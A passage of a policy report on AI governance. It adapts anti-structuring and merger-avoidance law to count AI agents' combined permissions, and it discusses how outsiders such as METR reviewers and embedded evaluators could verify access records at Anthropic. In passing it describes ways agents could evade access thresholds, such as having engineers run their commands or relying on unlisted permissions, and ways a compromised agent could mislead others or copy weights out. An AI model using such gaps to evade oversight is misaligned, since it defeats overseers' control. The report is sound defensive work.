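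This is the closest legal model for the tests of separation above. FinCEN has the bank look at how the companies actually operate, rather than rely on their legal form alone or treat common ownership as enough to combine them. An assessor could similarly start from the agents' separate accounts, then check whether the agents share credentials, memory or a manager.

An earlier ruling, FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), concerns a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company had to file a report because it knew about both. The number of recipients did not matter. At an AI developer, the owners of two systems might each see one small permission while a central record shows both. By analogy, the developer should have to add them up, since neither owner can see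 the total.

A weakness of the banking rule is that it applies only if the bank knows the transactions are connected. The equivalent rule for casinos defines knowledge more explicitly. According to CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, a casino is deemed to know what its employees know through their work, including what they learn from examining its books and logs. A rule for AI developers should go further and treat a developer as knowing what its permission records show, even if nobody has read them. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the threshold by never adding up the access its agents have.

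Adding up transactions doesn't catch everyone who splits them. A customer could deposit $9,900 on each of several days, and the bank wouldn't combine the deposits because they fall on different business days. But FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* explains that these deposits are still illegal *structuring* if the customer made them to avoid a report. The offence can involve any amount, any number of banks and any number of days, according to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

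The offence of structuring depends on purpose, which is hard to establish. The FFIEC manual warns examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring. A shop might take in that much cash. The bank may need to look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer.

Structuring is among the crimes that banks most often report suspecting, according to the same manual. This suggests that a clear numerical threshold gives people a strong reason to split up their activity. But the reports record suspicions rather than convictions, and they don't show how many people the law deters or fails to catch.

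### How merger law treats divided deals

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions, then wait while the agencies review the deal. For 2026, the minimum deal size is $133.9 million, according to Covington's *FTC Announces 2026 Update of Jurisdictional and Fee Thresholds* (2026).

For many deals, the Act is itself a conjunctive trigger, since both the deal and the companies must be large enough. One party needs annual sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other at least $267.8 million, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*. But when a deal is worth more than $535.5 million, the size of the companies no longer matters. An AI rule could similarly drop the access condition once a model's capability reaches a higher threshold. The developer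 would then have to make an alignment argument no matter how it divided access.

Merger law uses a much broader unit than banking law. Chan Robles' *16 C.F.R. Part 801—Coverage Rules* defines a "person" as an ultimate parent and everything it controls, so two companies under one parent are a single buyer even if they operate independently. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also covers holdings through agents and others acting on a buyer's behalf, so a buyer can't escape the rules by having someone else hold what it buys. This provision would be useful for AI, since a developer could otherwise give a sensitive permission to a contractor's agent. The broad definition of a person would be less useful, because it would combine all of a developer's agents.

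Several rules require companies to add purchases together, regardless of why they split them. A buyer must always combine what it acquires from the same seller in one transaction, according to an FTC overview. It may also have to add earlier asset purchases from that seller, and LegalFix's *Section 801.13* gives the look-back period as 180 days.

But the result can depend on the order of the purchases. Suppose a company buys $80 million of another company's shares, which is too little to report, then $80 million of its assets. It must add the two, and the $160 million total is above the minimum. If it buys the assets first and then the shares, it doesn't add them, even if the purchases are only a few weeks apart. The regulations include a similar pair of examples, reproduced by CustomsMobile. An AI rule should not depend on whether an agent gets the right to merge code before or after the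 right to launch training jobs. Counting each permission once avoids this problem, because the total is the same in any order.

Merger law also has a general rule against avoidance. If companies use a device to avoid notification, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of an owner who wants to sell 20 hardware stores to one buyer for more than $50 million, the example's minimum for notification. The parties sign five contracts for four stores each, at $12 million per contract, and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is below the minimum, but the purpose appears to be avoidance, so the law treats them as a single deal.

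In 2016, Canon bought a medical-equipment company from Toshiba. A newly created company paid $900 for all the voting shares, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to take control later. Neither purchase required notification by itself. The FTC argued in a 2019 article that Toshiba had in substance already sold the business to Canon, because the new company would eventually hand over its shares for a fixed fee and had no reason to care how the business performed. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the case.

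Toshiba had a genuine business reason for the arrangement, since it urgently needed the money. But the FTC didn't consider this a defence, because Toshiba got the money sooner by delaying the notification. A structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to notification would be acceptable. In 2020, FTC staff expressed this as a "but for" test of whether the companies would have chosen the same structure if they hadn't had to notify anyone.

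However, a company doesn't break the merger rule by buying shares worth less than the minimum, even if it does so to avoid a review, because the real purchase is that small. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the same answer for companies that deliberately set a price just below the minimum.

HSF Kramer describes enforcement as sporadic and limited to fairly clear cases. It also discusses a disputed deal from December 2025, in which the chip maker NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a smaller rival, and hired many of Groq's key employees. The companies apparently didn't notify the agencies, because the FTC doesn't count hiring or a non-exclusive licence as an acquisition of assets. Two US senators suggested that this might be illegal avoidance. HSF Kramer disagrees,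 partly because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a general rule against avoidance can treat the parts of a divided deal as one, but may not cover something the underlying law never counted. Likewise, if an AI rule counts only permissions to use software tools, an agent that gets engineers to run its commands may stay below the threshold even though no one has split up its access.

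### What carries over to AI agents

The table shows how differently these rules treat purpose.

| Rule | Does purpose matter? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up cash transactions | No | The bank knows that the transactions are by or for the same person, and they exceed $10,000 in one business day. |
| Ban on structuring | Yes | The customer divides or arranges cash transactions to avoid a report, even if no day's total exceeds $10,000. |
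| Adding up acquisitions | No | The result depends on what the company buys, from whom and when. |
| Ban on avoiding merger notification | Yes | The deal must require notification once the agencies disregard the device. |

An AI rule should rely mainly on adding up access regardless of purpose, so that an assessor doesn't have to prove a motive. This is fair if the only consequence is that the developer must write an alignment argument. It would be reasonable, though, to reserve penalties for developers that knowingly conceal what their agents can do together.

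Copying the ban on structuring would be a mistake. Someone who deposits $9,900 to avoid a report deprives the authorities of information and does nothing useful. But a developer that stays below an access threshold by removing an agent's right to release code has made the agent less dangerous, even if the developer only wants to avoid the paperwork. Merger law is a better model because it lets companies avoid a filing by making a deal that really is smaller.

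Access is also harder to add up than money, because the value of two permissions depends on how they overlap and combine. The counting period matters less for access than for cash, since an agent usually keeps a permission until someone withdraws it. A rule can require counting every permission the agents currently hold, then checking the past few weeks for permissions the developer granted one after another.

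A bank also has little to gain by miscounting its customers' transactions, whereas an AI developer would be counting its own agents' access. The developer should therefore have to show that agents are separate before counting them separately, which reverses the starting assumption in FinCEN's guidance.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or company framework. In it, a "protected system" is one the developer has listed as sensitive, such as its training software or a live service.

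1. *Group.* The developer must treat agents as one group if they can act on the same protected system or influence another agent that can. This includes agents that contractors run on its behalf.
2. *Total.* The group's access is the total value of its permissions, counting each shared permission once. The total includes permissions that the developer withdrew in the past 30 days.
3. *Joint effects.* Whatever its total, the group meets the access threshold if those permissions together allow it to change a protected system, start a training run or copy model weights out of the company without an independent check.
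4. *Independent check.* A check is independent only if a person or a different model carries it out. The agents under review must not be able to instruct the checker, use its credentials or alter its memory, and no managing agent may control both sides. Tests with planted flaws must show that the checker catches nearly all the flaws that the other safeguards miss. The developer must provide the evidence.
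5. *Knowledge.* The developer counts as knowing whatever its permission records and logs show.
6. *Purpose.* The developer's reasons for dividing access don't affect the result. A real reduction in access is never a breach, but knowingly concealing joint access is.

The table applies the clause to several versions of the example. In each one, the agents work on the same protected system.

| Arrangement | Total | Joint effect without an independent check? | Threshold met? |
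|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents read the same code, and each also reads a different set of test results | 8 | No | No |
| Three agents running the same model write, approve and release code | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| The same three permissions, but each agent gets its own only after the previous agent has finished and lost its own | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Two agents write and release code, and a person who passes the planted-flaw test approves it | 6 | No | No |
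| Three agents divide the six grants from the earlier example | 11.5 | Yes | Yes |

The first two arrangements have the same point total, but they differ under the third paragraph of the clause. The third arrangement resembles the sale of hardware stores on successive days, and the 30-day period keeps it within the rule. In the fourth, the developer avoids the threshold by adding a person who can actually stop a harmful change, a response the rule should encourage.

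Under the 30-day period, a developer that removes a dangerous permission gets no credit for it until the period ends. This drawback is acceptable if the obligation is to write an argument, but it would be a poor reason to delay removing the permission.

The definition of a group could cause more trouble. If every agent can write to a company-wide document store that every other agent reads, each can influence all the others, so the group includes every agent in the company. Its total would then almost certainly exceed 10. A developer could fix this by restricting which agents can write to the store, which would also make it harder for one compromised agent to mislead the rest. To find such links, the developer would need an inventory of what its agents share. Chu proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would list an agent's model weights, prompts and connected tools as well as its code.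 A developer could compare these lists to see which agents use the same components, but it would still need to record who can instruct whom.

The clause also lets the developer choose which systems to list as protected. If the developer leaves its release software off the list, three agents could control that software together without counting as a group. Someone outside the teams that use the agents therefore needs to approve the list, and a reviewer should be able to add to it.

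## How outsiders could check what access AI agents have

The sample clause works only if the developer's permission records are accurate, and the developer writes those records itself. To find out whether the agent with six grants has 11.5 points of access or only the 4 points in its last assessment, an outside checker has to examine the records and then test them against the systems themselves. Watching the agent work isn't enough, because an agent that can launch training jobs may go months without launching one.

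### The records a checker would need

A checker would need four things:

- *A dated inventory* of the developer's agents, giving each one's model, accounts and permissions, and who can instruct it.
- *A log of grants and removals*, with the date, the reason and the person who approved each change.
- *The reviewed baseline*, as the assessors recorded it at the time.
- *Proof that the inventory matches the live systems.*

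The inventory and the log can be checked against each other:

**Later inventory = earlier inventory + grants − removals**

Suppose an agent's January inventory lists five permissions, the log shows six grants and one removal since then, and the June inventory lists nine permissions. It should list ten, so either someone removed a permission without logging it or the June inventory is incomplete. Comparing the figures won't reveal a permission that is missing from both the log and the inventory, such as one the agent borrows from a user's account.

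| Record | Can the developer produce it? | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes, mostly from the systems that issue accounts and credentials. Borrowed accounts and contractors' agents take more work. | Only with access to those systems. |
| Log of changes | Yes, from the day it starts keeping one. Older changes may be impossible to reconstruct. | Partly, by comparing it with two inventories and questioning the people who approved a sample of grants. |
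| Reviewed baseline | Yes, if the assessors wrote down the agent's access. | Yes, if the outsider received a copy at the time. |
| Match with live systems | Yes, by running its own tests. | Only by testing the systems or watching someone else do so. |

A developer could rewrite an old baseline to make later growth look smaller. To rule this out, it can publish a *hash* of the baseline file on the day of the assessment. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An outsider who later receives the baseline can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. Until then, the public learns practically nothing about the contents from the hash.

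A checker could test the live systems by picking agents at random and seeing whether each can do something its list doesn't allow. If 5% of a company's agents have an unlisted permission, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one agent in 2,000 has such a permission, the chance falls to 3%. Random checks are therefore a good way to find widespread carelessness, but they are likely to miss a single dangerous exception.

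Starting from the sensitive systems takes far less time than testing thousands of agents. For example, the software that stores the training code has its own list of accounts that can change it. A checker can read that list, trace each account to a person or an agent, and look for agents missing from the inventory. This method can miss agents that act through an engineer or a scheduled program.

None of this is possible from outside the company. Customers can't even confirm which model is answering them, as the *Silent Updates* scorecard found, and they never see the internal agents. But an outsider with permission to test internal systems can learn a lot quickly. One of METR's staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

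Tests of live systems are important because a company can unknowingly misdescribe its own controls. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly believed that its 2026 cybersecurity tests were isolated. It also didn't notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters against misuse, until shortly before disclosing it in August, according to rud.is. Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes, and doing so revealed transcripts that Anthropic's first search for incidents had missed. That search had relied on an AI agent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

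Anthropic plans to collect some of the necessary records. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The policy links this goal to the automated R&D threshold, which Anthropic now considers met. However, activity logs don't show permissions that an agent has never used, so a checker would still need the inventory.

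### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published the outside review most relevant so far to agents' access. It covers one section of Anthropic's August report, on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. In response to the company's comments, METR made small changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

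METR had more varied material for some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. None of these directly tests live permissions, but an interviewer can at least ask an engineer what an agent can do and compare the answer with the report.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

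Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Capability is also easier for an outsider to measure. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could draw on its own tests of the length of software tasks that various Claude models can complete. It depends much more on what Anthropic chooses to show it to learn what happens inside the company.

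A conclusion that relies on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next model, which could also inherit any permissions missing from the records. Reviewers who see only a written report cannot find these omissions.

### Anthropic's external-review clause

The withheld examples also matter for deciding when Anthropic must let outsiders review its reports. Its policy makes a full external review mandatory only when two conditions hold together:

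- *The report covers a "highly capable" model.* This means that Anthropic has concluded that the model crosses the automated R&D threshold.
- *The public version is "significantly redacted".* This means that it omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only that version can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

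The clause therefore has the same structure as a trigger that combines capability with access, except that redaction takes the place of access. Anthropic judges both conditions itself and doesn't have to commission a review unless both are met. A review wouldn't be mandatory for a less capable model, even if the model had unsupervised merge rights across all the company's training code and the report on it were heavily redacted.

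The August report shows that whether a review is required can depend on who judges capability. Anthropic had not yet concluded that any model had crossed the threshold, so the clause didn't require a review. METR later found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it. If METR had been the judge and had erred on the side of caution, the first condition would have been met. The second was arguably met, since the withheld examples changed the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, so the omission may not have been serious enough to meet the definition.

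Anthropic's November announcement may not satisfy the first condition for the next report. The condition depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold, while the announcement relied on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic could argue that none of the models in the report is "highly capable" by itself, but that reading would be strained because the policy says the threshold is intended to reflect the company's definition of highly capable models.

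The condition about redactions presumably also applies to Anthropic's plans for the automated R&D threshold, although the policy's wording there seems to promise more. The plans include publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one expert and disinterested party, with no mention of redactions. But according to a footnote, these plans only summarise commitments made elsewhere.

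Others besides the chief executive have a say. The policy treats a report as significantly redacted if it fits the definition in the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This most naturally means that any one of the four is enough. The trust can also request a review whether or not the two conditions hold, and it must approve the reviewers. These are real checks, but the trust would need to know that an agent's access had grown before it had a reason to request a review.

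The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trust. Anthropic needs both bodies to approve the report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its risks with those other developers already create.

Staff can also object to redactions. At least 200 employees receive the report with nothing removed, and Anthropic expects them to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full report, but they now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and to the sensitivity of some information, but the change leaves fewer people able to spot a misleading omission.

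In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund criticised the conditions for review as narrow and wrote that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". They wrote this before Anthropic gave the trust the power to request reviews. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do this work. Williams and Freund replied that committing to use such organisations would help create them.

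One good effect of the condition about redactions is that Anthropic can avoid a mandatory review by publishing more, which gives outsiders some of what the review would have provided. The capability condition doesn't have this effect, because the easiest way to avoid a review under it is to decide that the model doesn't meet it.

If a full review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. But the subject of the review is the report, and the clause gives reviewers no right to inspect permission logs or test an agent's account. Anthropic also expects to spend only "some time" on follow-up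 questions.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that the company published its reports on time, but would have no inventory of permissions to check, because the policy doesn't require one.

### Reports to authorities and from employees

Confidential reports to authorities could include details that a developer won't publish, such as which agents can change its training code. Under SB 53, California already receives summaries of developers' assessments of internal use, and signatories of the EU code give their Model Reports to the AI Office. But Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what is expected under both regimes, so an authority may learn little more than the public does, apart from the redacted passages. The developer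 also writes these reports, so an official without access to its systems can question a report but can't tell whether it leaves out an agent.

The duty to follow a published framework is only as useful as the framework. Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate quoted earlier, complained that Anthropic's framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when a company doesn't yet know which controls work, but keeping an accurate list of its AI agents' permissions would hardly limit which controls it could try.

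Employees are better placed than officials to notice a false record. An engineer who approves 240 changes a day, for example, knows how much supervision a "supervised" agent actually gets. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient, and promises to investigate reports and protect the people who make them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic substantiates and considers a material safety risk. Anthropic may tell the public about those, but doesn't have to. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

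These protections have gaps when the concern is an agent's access. The internal process is for breaches of the policy, and the policy doesn't require a new assessment each time an agent gains a permission, so an engineer who sees the agent in the example pass 10 points may have found something dangerous that breaks no rule. SB 53 adds legal protection, including for reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who grants permissions as a minor part of another job may not qualify. If a developer promised in its framework to keep an accurate inventory, a false entry would be a breach that staff could report.

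### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator working inside the company could check the records against the live systems. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement regardless of what other developers did.

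The first access terms followed on October 15. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports in a Japanese news article that Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only a report because they agreed their terms before this arrangement. An evaluator with the new access could, at least in principle, check the list of accounts that can change the training code against what the company had written.

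*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. A legal duty would matter because a company can withdraw voluntary access just when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. It would also cover developers that never volunteer access. Amodei notes that a White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

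### Security, trade secrets and independence

A complete inventory of agents' permissions would help an attacker choose which account to steal. Every outsider with access to it is another person an attacker could trick or bribe. These risks are a good reason not to publish the inventory, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a few evaluators. They can read it on company hardware without taking copies, and they rarely need permission to change anything. Anthropic already shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Live systems are more sensitive than a report, so the evaluators' own accounts should be listed in the inventory and expire like anyone else's.

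Trade secrets are a bigger problem when evaluators want to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence.

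Findings about access should be easier to publish than findings about research speed. A reviewer could report that the company last assessed an agent in January, that the agent's access has since passed the threshold, and that 3 of 60 sampled agents had permissions missing from the inventory. None of these findings would help a competitor train a better model. METR's pilot assessment of agents inside four companies suggests that this kind of limited disclosure can work. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

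The objection about independence is harder to answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw.

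Anthropic's rules for mandatory reviews wouldn't necessarily exclude METR. They bar organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic. They also bar individual reviewers and their superiors from having such an interest or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy defines a close relationship as family, romance or a shared home, so a friendship between people who work in the same building doesn't count. The policy also requires reviewers to have a reason to be candid, and advises against organisations that depend entirely on AI companies' continued cooperation, for example. METR could publish research without Anthropic's cooperation, but it couldn't do this kind of review.

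METR's record is some evidence that it is candid. METR (2026) concluded in May that the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and kept the original available so that readers could compare the two. The October review was also critical. But METR accepted each time that the risk was low, so these reviews don't show what would happen if a reviewer concluded that Anthropic should stop using a profitable model.

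In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race it proposes to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Legislation could address much of this concern if a public authority chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access. For now, Anthropic chooses which evaluators get access, though it needs the trust's approval for formal reviews of its Risk Reports.

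Six evaluators can't follow everything that thousands of agents do, but they could check every account that can change the training code, start a training run or copy model weights, and repeat the check without warning. A developer that expected surprise checks would have to keep its records accurate all year, including for agents that the evaluators never examine.
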